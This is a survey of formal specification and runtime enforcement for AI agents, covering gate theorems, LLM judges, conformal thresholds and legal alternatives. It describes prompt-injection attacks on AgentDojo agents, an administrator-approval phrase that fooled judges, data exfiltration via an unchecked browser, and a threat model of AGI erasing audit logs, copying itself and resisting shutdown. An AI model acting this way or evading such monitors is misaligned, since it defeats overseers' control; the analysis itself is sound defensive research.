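# Formal specification and runtime enforcement of AI system behaviour

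## What it means to specify and enforce behaviour

A formal specification states what a system must or must not do, in a language precise enough for a machine to decide whether a given run of the system complies. In runtime enforcement, a program checks the system's actions against the specification while the system runs, and blocks, changes or delays those that would violate it. Computer scientists worked out the basic ideas between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly for operating systems and programs that run in parallel. Researchers now apply them to agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that act by calling outside tools such as email, payment services or databases.

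Firms and governments have older means of control, chiefly legal contracts, audits and liability for harm. These may not be able to constrain what an AI system does if nobody has stated precisely what its actions mean and which of them it must not take. Whether they can depends partly on how much of the system's conduct people can write down in a form that a machine can check.

### An assistant with two tools

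Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of agent guardrails, uses the example of an assistant that acts for one user through an email tool and a payment tool. It works under three rules:

- The personal-data rule: never email personal data to anyone outside a list of approved recipients.
- The cap rule: never let the transfers to any one recipient in one day add up to more than a fixed sum.
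- The revocation rule: once the user has withdrawn access, send nothing more.

A tool call is a request the assistant makes to a tool. It carries arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. A trace is the ordered record of the actions the assistant has taken in one run.

A program can check the cap rule exactly. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and before each transfer it tests whether *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *spent* is the total so far, *v* is the amount requested and *c* is the cap. With a cap of 500 and 450 already sent, it allows a request for 50 but rejects one for 60. The date has to come from a clock that the assistant cannot influence, because otherwise the assistant could get a new allowance by supplying a different date. The revocation rule needs only one stored bit, which flips when the user withdraws access.

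The personal-data rule is harder to check because deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, whereas looking up a recipient on the approved list is exact. "The man in room 4 is doing better" may identify someone to a nurse and nobody to a stranger. In practice, a classifier or a second language model scores each email, and the program blocks the email if the score passes a threshold. Such a judge can flag harmless emails and miss harmful ones, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other. Ray therefore separates this rule, which only a fallible judge can evaluate, from the cap and revocation rules, which a program can check from the data in the calls.

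Even an exact check is exact only relative to a semantics, a precise account of what each expression or action means. The English wording leaves open whether two bank accounts that belong to one person count as one recipient or two, and whether "sending" under the revocation rule includes transfers or only emails. Someone has to settle both questions before a program can apply the rules, and if they choose poorly, the program will enforce the wrong rule even when it runs correctly. In what follows, "send" covers both emails and transfers.

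### Proving, watching and stopping

Formal verification means proving, before the system runs, that every behaviour of the system, or of a mathematical model of it, meets the specification. Runtime monitoring means checking the trace against the specification while the system runs. Runtime enforcement adds the power to intervene, whereas a monitor that only raises an alarm lets the payment go through. A gate is an enforcement program that decides on each action before it takes effect. In Ray's model, the gate can allow the tool call, block it, or substitute a different one.

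*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, sorts checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. Before execution, a checker can examine the assistant's whole plan, such as "read the invoice, pay it, email a receipt". This works as long as the assistant keeps to the plan, but it may not if it reads an unexpected email halfway through. During execution, a gate checks each call in light of what has already happened. A check after execution can use the complete trace to find violations that a hurried check would miss, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

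An old technique checks conditions both before and after a program runs. A precondition must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. A tool contract attaches such a pair to a tool. For the payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and within the cap, and the postcondition that the user's balance has fallen by exactly that amount. A machine can check the precondition before the call and stop the payment if it fails. It can check the postcondition only after the call, so a failure there reveals a fault when the money has already moved.

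### Safety and liveness

Lamport has traced the distinction between safety and liveness to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on programs that run once and stop. Floyd proved partial correctness, meaning that a program started with its precondition true can stop only with its postcondition true, and termination, meaning that the program does stop. Programs made of several parallel processes are often not meant to stop, so Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalised partial correctness to safety properties, which require that something not happen, and termination to liveness properties, which require that something happen.

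The cap rule, which limits the assistant's transfers to 500, is a safety property, while "every transfer is eventually followed by a receipt" is a liveness property. They differ in when a violation becomes certain. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise by treating a property as a set of infinite executions, where an execution that ends counts as repeating its last state forever. A property *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into *P*. For example, once the assistant has sent 510, nothing it does later can undo the breach. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that is in *P*. However long a receipt has been missing, it may still come. With a deadline, such as "a receipt within 24 hours", the receipt rule becomes a safety property, because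 the breach is final once the deadline has passed.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require that the assistant send nothing until the user confirms, which is a safety property, and that the user eventually confirm, which is a liveness property. A gate that must decide immediately on each irreversible action can enforce only the safety part, as Ray proves under stated assumptions.

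As the software newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A gate that blocks every email and transfer keeps all three of the assistant's rules but makes the assistant useless. Dantas and colleagues therefore use the safe success rate as their main measure, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking the specification. If an assistant completes 70 tasks out of 100 but breaks a rule in 20 of those 70, its safe success rate is 50 per cent. A task that the gate permanently blocks also counts as a failure.

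### The revocation rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of languages for stating what holds at which steps of a trace. Linear temporal logic, the member that researchers use most often for agents, originally described infinite traces. An assistant's run ends, so the version for finite traces fits it better; the standard reference is De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, from 2013. In that logic the revocation rule reads:

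G (revoke → Xʷ G ¬send)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *revoke* and *send* are atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. *revoke* is true at a step where the user withdraws access, and *send* at a step where an email or a transfer goes out.
- ¬ means "not".
- → means "if the left side holds, so does the right".
- G means "always": what follows it holds at the current step and at every later one.
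- Xʷ, "weak next", means that what follows it holds at the next step, if there is a next step.

If the user withdraws access at any step, the assistant sends nothing from the next step until the end of the run.

The small *w* marks weak next. *LeanLTL* (2025), which puts several variants of the logic into one framework, distinguishes weak next from strong next. At the last step of a trace, where no next step exists, strong next is false and weak next is true. If the formula used strong next, a run that ended with the user's withdrawal would count as a violation, although the assistant had done nothing wrong.

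Suppose a trace has four steps: an email, a transfer, a withdrawal of access, and another email. Because *revoke* holds at step three, the formula requires *send* to be false from step four onwards, but *send* is true at step four. The trace therefore violates the formula, and no later steps can undo the violation, so the rule is a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider. A gate that used one bit of memory to record the withdrawal would have blocked the second email.

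Two more operators cover most other rules. F means "eventually", at this step or a later one, and *p* U *q*, "until", means that *q* holds at some point and *p* holds at every step before it. The receipt rule becomes G (transfer → F receipt). In the finite version of the logic, this formula is false on a finished trace that contains a transfer but no receipt. If the same steps occur in the middle of a run, the formula is still undecided, because the receipt may still arrive. A check after execution can therefore give a verdict on the receipt rule, but a gate cannot, because it has to act without knowing when the run will end.

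The meaning of "safety" has also broadened. Dantas and colleagues call any temporal-logic formula about an agent's actions and states a "safety property". The receipt rule would qualify under this definition, but not under the older, narrower one that the theorems about gates require.

The cap rule is awkward to express in this notation, because atomic propositions are only true or false and do not keep running totals. Ray handles it with an automaton (a simple abstract machine) that keeps a counter for each recipient and day. *LeanLTL* describes another approach, which extends the logic by replacing atomic propositions with formulas from an underlying theory, such as arithmetic.

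### Where the gate has to stand

A correctly specified rule has no effect on a payment that bypasses the check that enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, addressed the same problem on shared computers, where a user with legitimate access might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The report set three requirements for this mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. It must always be invoked, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

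Anderson showed how an existing system failed. The HIS 635 computer had a hardware check that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but its operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

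The requirements fit the assistant imperfectly. A sentence in the assistant's instructions that forbids large transfers is not a gate, because text in an incoming email can steer what the assistant proposes. The check has to run in a separate program that the assistant cannot edit. That program can be short for the cap and revocation rules, but for the personal-data rule it has to consult a judge. If the judge is a language model, that part of the gate cannot meet the third requirement.

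*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder three years after Anderson's work, named the second requirement complete mediation, a term still in use. It requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, every route to an effect must pass through the gate. If the assistant also has a web browser and can log in to the bank's site, a gate on the payment tool alone does not enforce the cap rule. Saltzer and Schroeder also applied the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are apt to forget it. They warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the system must update remembered results whenever someone's authority changes. A gate that approved the assistant at nine o'clock and relies on that approval at ten will break the revocation rule if the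 user withdrew access at half past nine.

### What contracts, audits and liability do

Saltzer and Schroeder mention contracts once, alongside barbed wire fences, as an external mechanism that may supply some of the protection a computer does not, then return to protection within the computer. External mechanisms act on people and firms, and mostly not while the system is running.

A legal contract is an agreement between people or firms that courts can enforce, such as a supplier's promise that the assistant will respect the transfer cap. The contract can influence how the supplier builds the assistant, but a court ordinarily steps in only after someone complains of a breach.

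In an audit, someone with a degree of independence examines a system, its records or its operator against stated criteria. Audits take place at intervals, before release or after a period of use, and lead to findings that someone else has to act on.

A liability rule determines who must compensate whom for a harm, whether or not the two had an agreement. It applies once the harm has occurred, and it influences what firms do beforehand only because they want to avoid paying.

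None of these can block an email before the assistant sends it. But law has an advantage over a gate, because a court can hear arguments about whether an email contained personal data, while a gate has to classify the email before it is sent. People disagree about whether courts and auditors can do their jobs without formal rules, or at least without reliable traces.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

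A theorem about gates applies to every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, so engineers can use it to identify rules that are not worth attempting with a given design. Whether a particular assistant satisfies those assumptions has to be checked separately. Machine-checked proofs are closer to actual software. They can establish that a gate's code never lets total spending exceed the cap, whatever the input, provided that the hardware and payment tool behave as the proof assumes. Such a proof can succeed even if the specification is wrong. A legal argument can show that a doctrine could apply to an agent's operator, but not whether a court would apply it.

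Experiments measure what happens with real models, but only for the tasks, models and attacks tested. Anderson observed that "tiger teams", which companies and agencies hired to break into their own computers, could reveal a flaw by succeeding but could not show that a system was secure by failing. Experimental evidence on language-model agents is also limited. Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of nine principal claims in the field and gave seven the lowest grade, each resting on one or two studies in narrow domains.

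Deployed systems show which checks operators will tolerate in daily use and what burdens those checks impose, though the operators usually decide what to publish. Court judgments, regulators' decisions and audit reports show whom institutions have held to account and on what grounds. These records arrive late and cover only harms that someone noticed and pursued.

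## Theorems on what a monitor can enforce

What a monitor can enforce depends on the information it has when it must act and on the ways it can intervene. The earliest theorem concerns monitors that can only halt the program, which is the weakest intervention.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor belong to this class. Such monitors use only the steps of the run in progress. Compilers and theorem provers fall outside the class because they examine a program's text and draw conclusions about every run it could produce.

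Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because no other properties meet all three of the following constraints. The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must pass or fail each run by itself. The monitor also has no information about later steps, and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject an unacceptable beginning even if some continuation would have made the run acceptable. Finally, any rejection must come after a finite number of steps.

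A monitor that sees only a single trace cannot exactly enforce rules about information flow. Suppose an assistant's emails must reveal nothing about a patient's diagnosis. Whether an email reveals something depends on what the assistant would have written if the diagnosis had been different, and a single trace doesn't show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies this one, such as "send nothing after opening the medical file", but it will then block many harmless emails.

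Schneider represents enforceable rules as security automata. The automaton checks each step before the program takes it, and ends the program if it has no transition for that step from its current state. The automaton for "send nothing after opening the file" has two states, one for before the file is open and one for after, and the second has no transition for sending. The automaton for the revocation rule has the same structure. Several automata can run at once and enforce all their rules, so the designer of the revocation monitor doesn't need to know about the cap. The designer does need to know every way the program can send a message, because an automaton cannot react to a step that nobody has labelled as sending.

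### Holding back and inserting actions

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only end the stream, a suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add actions. An edit automaton can do all three.

The paper sets two conditions for comparing these machines fairly. A monitor is sound if the actions that reach the outside world always obey the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Transparency rules out a monitor that suppresses every action.

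Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's first analysis covered only runs that end. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they extended it to runs that may go on forever and proved that edit automata can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties. Roughly, such a property accepts an endless run when the run keeps reaching points where it could acceptably have stopped. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

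"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a renewal property. When the program tries to make a payment, an edit automaton holds it in a buffer. If a confirmation follows, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. If none ever follows, the automaton never releases the payment, so the output contains no unconfirmed payment.

This works only if the payment can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a monitor often has to pass on each action as the program produces it, because an interactive program needs a returned value before it can continue. An assistant that waits for a transaction number would be stuck. If the confirmation is the payee's acknowledgement that the money has arrived, it will never come while the payment is in the buffer.

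### Events that the monitor cannot prevent

Conversely, no monitor can enforce certain safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Any violation shows in finite time, so this is a safety property, but halting the program cannot prevent a violation because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

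Basin et al. (2012) turned this observation into a general theory. They separate controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from those it can only observe, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for enforcing a rule when a system produces both kinds. The assistant's emails and transfers are controllable, while the user's withdrawal of access and the passing of time are only observable. The gate can still enforce the revocation rule, because a violation requires an email or transfer after the withdrawal, and the gate can prevent those.

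The rule "a receipt within 24 hours of every transfer" is a safety property, but it is violated when the deadline passes without a receipt, which a monitor cannot block. A monitor that can only block actions would therefore have to refuse every transfer in advance. A monitor that can insert actions could issue the receipt itself before the deadline.

### Gates over irreversible actions

An agent's emails and payments usually cannot be held in a buffer or undone. Ray's first theorem, in a preprint under review, concerns gates for such actions. The gate receives each proposed action and the record of actions already carried out. If it blocks an action, nothing happens in the outside world and the agent may propose something else. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to every yes-or-no question on which the rule being enforced depends.

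Soundness here means that, whatever the agent proposes, the actions carried out never violate the rule. Transparency, which is stricter here than in the theory of edit automata, means that if the agent's proposals comply, the gate must let each one through unchanged at the step when the agent proposes it. Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions if and only if three things hold: the rule is a safety property, an automaton of the same kind as the gate can recognise which finite traces have not yet violated it, and the rule permits at least one run. Ligatti and colleagues had similarly found that their monitors can enforce every computable safety property except the one that forbids everything.

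One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton on the actions carried out so far and blocks a proposed action exactly when it would take the automaton into a violating state. The gate prevents every violation, and it never blocks a compliant agent, because such an agent never proposes an action that leads to a violating state.

For the other direction, suppose that a sound and transparent gate exists for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless trace *x* breaks the rule although every finite beginning of *x* has a compliant continuation. Let the agent propose the actions of *x* one by one. At each step, the history and the proposal also occur in some compliant trace, where transparency requires the gate to allow the action. The gate decides from the history and the proposal alone, so it must allow the action in *x* too. It therefore allows all of *x*,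 so it is not sound, contrary to assumption. The same reasoning shows that the violation-free beginnings are exactly those on which the gate never intervenes, so the gate serves as the automaton that recognises them.

The last step of this argument needs a small repair. Ray's definition of soundness rules out only runs with a finite beginning that already guarantees a violation, and *x* has no such beginning. By that definition, a gate that allowed everything would be sound for the confirmation rule. The proof works if soundness also requires an endless run to comply as a whole, as in Ligatti and colleagues' definition.

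The confirmation rule shows how irreversible actions limit what a monitor can enforce. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must act immediately. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. If it allows the payment, the agent may keep sending emails forever without confirming, and the payment cannot be undone. Substituting a different action would change a compliant run, while substituting an equivalent payment would leave the same problem. Deciding at random does not help either. An engineer can instead change the rule to require confirmation before payment, which makes it a safety property, or have the payment tool queue transfers so that they can still be held back.

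### The transfer cap as a counter automaton

The cap rule meets both of the theorem's requirements. With a cap of 500, its automaton, which counts transfers by recipient and day, handles a short run like this:

| Request | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 300 to Ana | 0 | 300 | allow | 300 |
| Monday, 400 to Ben | 0 | 400 | allow | 400 |
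| Monday, 250 to Ana | 300 | 550 | block | 300 |
| Monday, 200 to Ana | 300 | 500 | allow | 500 |
| Tuesday, 250 to Ana | 0 | 250 | allow | 250 |

The third request leaves Ana's counter at 300 because no money moved. On Tuesday she has a new counter, so the automaton never needs to reset an old one.

Someone writing a rule set may also want to check, before using it, whether it can ever forbid anything, since rules that never fire probably contain a mistake. Ray shows that a program can always determine this for rules like the cap. The counters only go up, so every total above 500 behaves alike and the analysis needs only the values from 0 to 501. Recipients do not affect one another, so the analysis can follow just one. Memory use grows moderately with the size of the rule set, but the running time may grow much faster.

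In a slightly richer rule language, no algorithm can decide for every rule set whether it will ever forbid an action. Two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero are enough to simulate any computer program. A rule set can therefore execute one instruction of a given program at each action and declare a violation when the program halts. Deciding whether that rule set ever forbids anything would mean deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Enforcing the rule set is still easy, because the gate executes only one instruction per action.

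### When a fallible judge decides

The theorem assumed correct answers, but no method always determines correctly whether an email contains personal data. Suppose a judge rates each email as low, medium or high risk. Of 100 emails that contain personal data, it rates 70 high, 25 medium and 5 low. Of 900 emails that contain none, it rates 18 high, 162 medium and 720 low.

A gate that blocks only emails rated high misses 30 per cent of the violations and stops 2 per cent of the harmless emails. If it also blocks those rated medium, it misses 5 per cent of the violations and stops 20 per cent of the harmless emails. To miss only 1 per cent of the violations, it must also block a random four fifths of the emails rated low, which means stopping 84 per cent of the harmless emails.

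These are the best results available from such ratings. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, implies that no rule has fewer false blocks at a given miss rate than one that blocks the most incriminating ratings first. Ray applies the lemma to gates and concludes that any wrapper or combination of rules that uses the same information is subject to the same limit, which only more information can change. Small miss rates also add up over a run. If an agent attempts 20 violations and the gate independently misses each with probability 5 per cent, the probability that at least one gets through is 64 per cent.

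More information helps only if the judge uses it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders, in the other. A language model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal ratings in the other 108, and one with half a billion did not distinguish the two versions in any pair. The experiment tests only one clue, so it does not show how accurately any of these models would judge ordinary traffic.

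### What a conformal certificate promises

An operator who accepts some misses can choose a threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past violations and doesn't assume how the judge's scores are distributed. Let *n* be the number of past violations, *H* the largest number of tool calls in a run, and *δ* the acceptable share of runs in which a violation gets through. The judge scores the *n* violations, and the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)*δ*/*H* rounded down. The gate blocks every proposal that scores at or above the threshold.

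With 99 past violations, runs of one call and a target of 10 per cent, *k* is 10. A new violation gets through only if it scores below the tenth lowest of the past ones, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 100 violations. If the new violation is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the probability of this is at most 10 per cent.

The certificate holds only on average over possible sets of examples and runs. It does not guarantee that one particular threshold is good, and it does not limit false blocks. For runs of 20 calls, the same 99 examples make *k* zero, so the procedure blocks everything. The operator would need at least 199 past violations to avoid this. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division by *H*, but requires past runs to be exchangeable with future ones.

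Ray tested the method on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted instructions are used to try to hijack an agent. Twenty-three judges scored the same 132 short texts, made up of 97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. When the target was to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, the procedure blocked everything for every judge, because each half of the data contained too few violations. At a 10 per cent target, with Gemma-2-9B as the judge, it missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of users' tasks. At 20 per cent, it missed 13.8 per cent, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4 per cent, so the true miss rate may exceed the target. The judges did not see the preceding conversation or tool output, and might do better or worse with that context.

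An attacker can also break the exchangeability assumption by writing violations that don't resemble past ones. If an attack raises the miss rate by at most *η* at every threshold, Ray's bound on the share of unsafe runs grows from *δ* to *δ* + *Hη*. With a target *δ* of 10 per cent, *H* = 20 calls and *η* = 2 percentage points, the bound is 50 per cent.

Real increases can be much larger. In a second experiment, Ray added a phrase to each of the 35 attackers' goals, using 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to claim an administrator's prior approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges. The result was inconclusive for the other three, including two Claude models whose measured miss rates fell. The experiment used one phrase and one threshold, so it shows that the judges are vulnerable but does not measure the worst case. A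 designer can tighten the threshold in advance to allow for attacks, but only with a proven upper limit on *η*. Proving such a limit for rewordings of natural language is an open problem. The cap and revocation rules are immune to this attack because they do not use the judge.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

A judge's scores on a fixed set of examples do not measure how the gate affects what the agent does next. A blocked agent may give up or try something else.

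Ray uses two hypothetical systems to prove that test data can fail to show this difference. Each system's first proposal violates the rule with probability *q*. If the gate allows that proposal, the second one is harmless. If the gate blocks it, system A becomes harmless, while system B makes a new proposal that violates the rule with probability *p*. The judge gives every proposal the same score. Logs recorded without a gate look the same for both systems, and so do the judge's test results.

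Suppose that the gate must stop every violation, and let *q* be 0.2 and *p* be 0.5. The gate then has to block every first proposal, which stops an average of 0.8 harmless proposals per run. It can allow the second proposal from system A but must also block the second from system B, which raises the average for B to 1.3. The operator cannot determine from the logs and scores which average to expect.

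If the operator has an accurate, finite model of how the agent responds to blocking, linear programming can find the best gate. Ray works through a case in which a blocked agent tries again. The second proposal gets the same score whether the first scored high or low, but it violates the rule with probability 0.6 after a high score and 0.02 after a low one. With 5 per cent of unsafe runs allowed, a gate that remembers the first score stops 0.551 harmless proposals per run. One that uses only the current score and the step number stops 0.863, and one with a fixed threshold stops 1.137. Nobody has such a model for a real language-model agent, so these figures illustrate the value of memory in principle.

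To look for the effect in practice, Ray ran an open agent with 7 billion parameters on 949 AgentDojo tasks that contained planted instructions. Without a gate, the attack succeeded 45 times. With a 3-billion-parameter judge in the gate, it succeeded 4 times, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of all tool calls and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold, the gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and the attack succeeded 30 times, but this reduction from 45 was not statistically significant across the groups of tasks.

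A second run compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was in place. The larger judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place. Some of this may be random variation, because the software behaved differently from run to run, though Ray attributes the new attacks to blocked agents that took a different path.

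The judges' ranking on fixed examples was also a poor guide to their performance as gates. On the banking texts, Gemma-2-9B scored a random violation higher than a random harmless task 92 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter judge. As a gate on the banking tasks, Gemma at its strictest tested threshold reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while the smaller judge stopped all 12. But the smaller judge blocked 91 per cent of the calls, against Gemma's 35 per cent, so the comparison reflects the thresholds as well as the judges. The banking texts also included only nine attacks, and these were instructions, whereas the gates had to score tool calls. The agent was weak by current standards, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about newer agents.

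### Rice's theorem and the two boundaries

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim about what monitoring cannot do. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, distinguishes the effects a system can produce from the effects its rules cover. Designers usually settle these separately, so some capabilities have no rule. In his example, an agent has an email tool, a database tool and a web browser, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive data. The agent queries the database, encodes the answer in a web address and opens that address in the browser, which nothing checks.

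McCann uses Rice's theorem (1953) to argue that such gaps are unavoidable in what he calls behavioural governance. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can always tell correctly from a program's text whether the program has it.

No checker can always tell from a program's text whether the program would ever exceed the transfer cap, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Given any program *M* that makes no transfers, we can write a new program that first runs *M* and then transfers 600. The new program exceeds the cap exactly when *M* halts, so checking it would determine whether *M* halts.

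McCann defines a behavioural governance function as one that receives a program and allows it if and only if its behaviour complies. The theorem rules out such a function. For example, if an agent writes Python scripts and runs them with full network access, no one can build a perfect screen that works by reading the scripts.

He then extends the conclusion to runtime monitors, arguing that they cannot determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. That is correct for a monitor that has to predict the action, but a gate checks the action only once the program proposes it. In the example above, if *M* halts, a request for 600 arrives and the gate refuses it after one comparison. If *M* never halts, no request arrives. The gate therefore enforces the cap without having to determine whether *M* halts.

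Rice's theorem limits the analysis of programs in advance, but it does not limit a gate that judges the trace so far and one visible action. The enforcement theorems support this. Ray's most general version, in which the gate may be any computable procedure, requires only a safety property and a way to decide whether a finite trace already violates it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, cited by Ligatti and colleagues, showed that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more than analysis of the text alone can.

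McCann's own remedy is a gate of this kind. He would separate computation from effect, so that the agent's code can only produce structured descriptions of the actions it requests, which he calls directives. A single boundary checks each directive and either carries it out or refuses it. The code can be arbitrarily complex, because the boundary never analyses it. McCann accepts that a monitor that can block actions is no longer a mere monitor in his sense. His case is therefore best read as an argument for complete mediation, which Anderson had already required on practical grounds. Rice's theorem adds a reason why inspecting an agent's code beforehand cannot replace complete mediation.

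The separation ensures that every effect is checked, but the check may still be too weak. In the browser example, the boundary would receive a directive to open a web address. If it checks only whether the agent has permission to browse, it will approve the request and the data will leave. To stop this, the boundary would have to recognise sensitive data inside the address, which requires either a stricter rule, such as a list of permitted addresses, or a fallible judge. McCann concedes that his architecture will faithfully carry out a bad policy. He also claims that no filter can reliably recognise harmful or private text. That claim rests on the vagueness of those categories and a record of successful attacks, and does not need Rice's theorem.

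He also calculates that a monitor covering 99 per cent of the routes to an effect will let at least one uncovered action through in 63 per cent of runs with 100 actions. This figure rests on the assumption that each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of taking an uncovered route. An ordinary agent might never take an uncovered route, while an attacker who knows of one would use it at the first opportunity, so the share of routes covered is a poor measure of the risk.

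The theorem rules out an advance check that is right about every program, but it allows one that never approves a bad program and sometimes rejects a good one. A conservative checker might reject any script that calls the payment tool inside a loop, although many such scripts would stay within the cap. Schneider also describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier does the hard part, writing a proof that the program obeys the rule, and attaches it to the program. The user's machine only has to check the proof, which is mechanical.

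Restricting the language has a similar effect, as McCann acknowledges. If the assistant may submit only fixed lists of calls, with every amount written out, a checker can add up transfers of 150, 200 and 100 to one recipient and approve the plan before any money moves. But the assistant can then no longer do tasks in which the next step depends on what it finds, such as paying whichever invoices are overdue.

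## Arguments on whether law can bind AI without formal rules

The theorems about gates describe what a program can stop, while law acts on the people and firms around the program. Asking whether law can bind an AI system without formal rules therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether law can change what developers and deployers (those who put an agent to work) do, and the second is whether it can prevent a particular action by a machine.

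Suppose the supplier of a payment assistant promises in a contract that transfers to any one recipient will never exceed 500 a day. The promise can be written in ordinary English and still lead the supplier's managers to test the assistant more thoroughly, restrict its access to accounts or install a gate that blocks transfers over the limit. But if they do nothing and the assistant requests a transfer of 600, the money leaves the account and the customer has a claim for damages.

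*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's distinction between law, such as a speed limit, which threatens a sanction after a violation, and architecture, such as a speed bump, which makes the violation difficult or impossible. The two can work together. When a court fines the owner of a building that disabled people cannot enter, it uses a sanction to enforce a design requirement. A statute could likewise require every payment assistant to have a gate. The law would then stop the transfer of 600, but only because somebody had turned the legal duty into a test that a program runs before the money moves.

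### The case that liability will fail

Critics of relying on law argue that a legal text does not run on the machine whose conduct it concerns. They add that sanctions come after the harm and may not deter an AI system, which has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. They also argue that some harms are impossible to trace or too large for any payment to compensate.

Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, builds these points into an argument that liability law, though workable for today's systems, will fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems with a thinking ability comparable to that of humans. His argument has these premises:

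- Companies will put profit ahead of preventing harm unless governments regulate them, and liability restrains them only by making harm expensive.
- Developers will probably build AGI by 2030.
- Liability needs a known culprit, but anyone can modify an open model and run it anonymously on consumer hardware.
- AGI systems will be able to defeat today's computer security and erase audit records.
- They will act strategically, for example by acquiring resources, copying themselves and preventing people from switching them off.
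- Human supervisors are too slow to control such systems, which could also manipulate, bribe or blackmail them.
- People, with help from AI, can express the necessary safety rules in mathematical language.
- AGI systems will be able to prove that their actions obey those rules, and small programs on secure hardware can check the proofs.

The last two premises support his alternative, "provable contracts", which he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2023. The rules are written in a formal language such as Lean. An agent submits each proposed action with a proof that the action complies with the rules, and a checker carries it out only if the proof is valid. For a transfer of 50 when 450 has already gone out, the proof is one line of arithmetic. Omohundro cites a checker for one proof language that is only 708 lines of Python. The division of labour is the same as in proof-carrying code,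 except that the untrusted agent now writes the proof.

The premises about security and tracing count against gates as well as liability. A system that can defeat computer security may be able to attack the checker, and someone who runs a modified model at home has no reason to submit proofs. Omohundro answers that AGI could also be used to prove that the checker's software is secure. He argues that anonymous models do harm mostly through their effects on the outside world, so email providers, cloud companies and drone makers could refuse to serve any model without a reliable record of its origin. This amounts to complete mediation across a whole economy. Some of those companies would bear the cost without the benefit, so a government would probably have to compel them. Omohundro also says that provable contracts must become part of the legal system, so his argument better supports adding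 gates to law than replacing it.

For an assistant like the one with the email tool, the weakest premise is that people can formalise the rules. Omohundro points out that physics, engineering and economics already have mathematical foundations, and that language models can help translate textbooks into formal language, though he expects the work to take enormous effort. "Personal data" has no such foundation. A proof that an email contains no personal data would hold only under a particular definition of the term, which the nurse who recognises the man in room 4 might not share.

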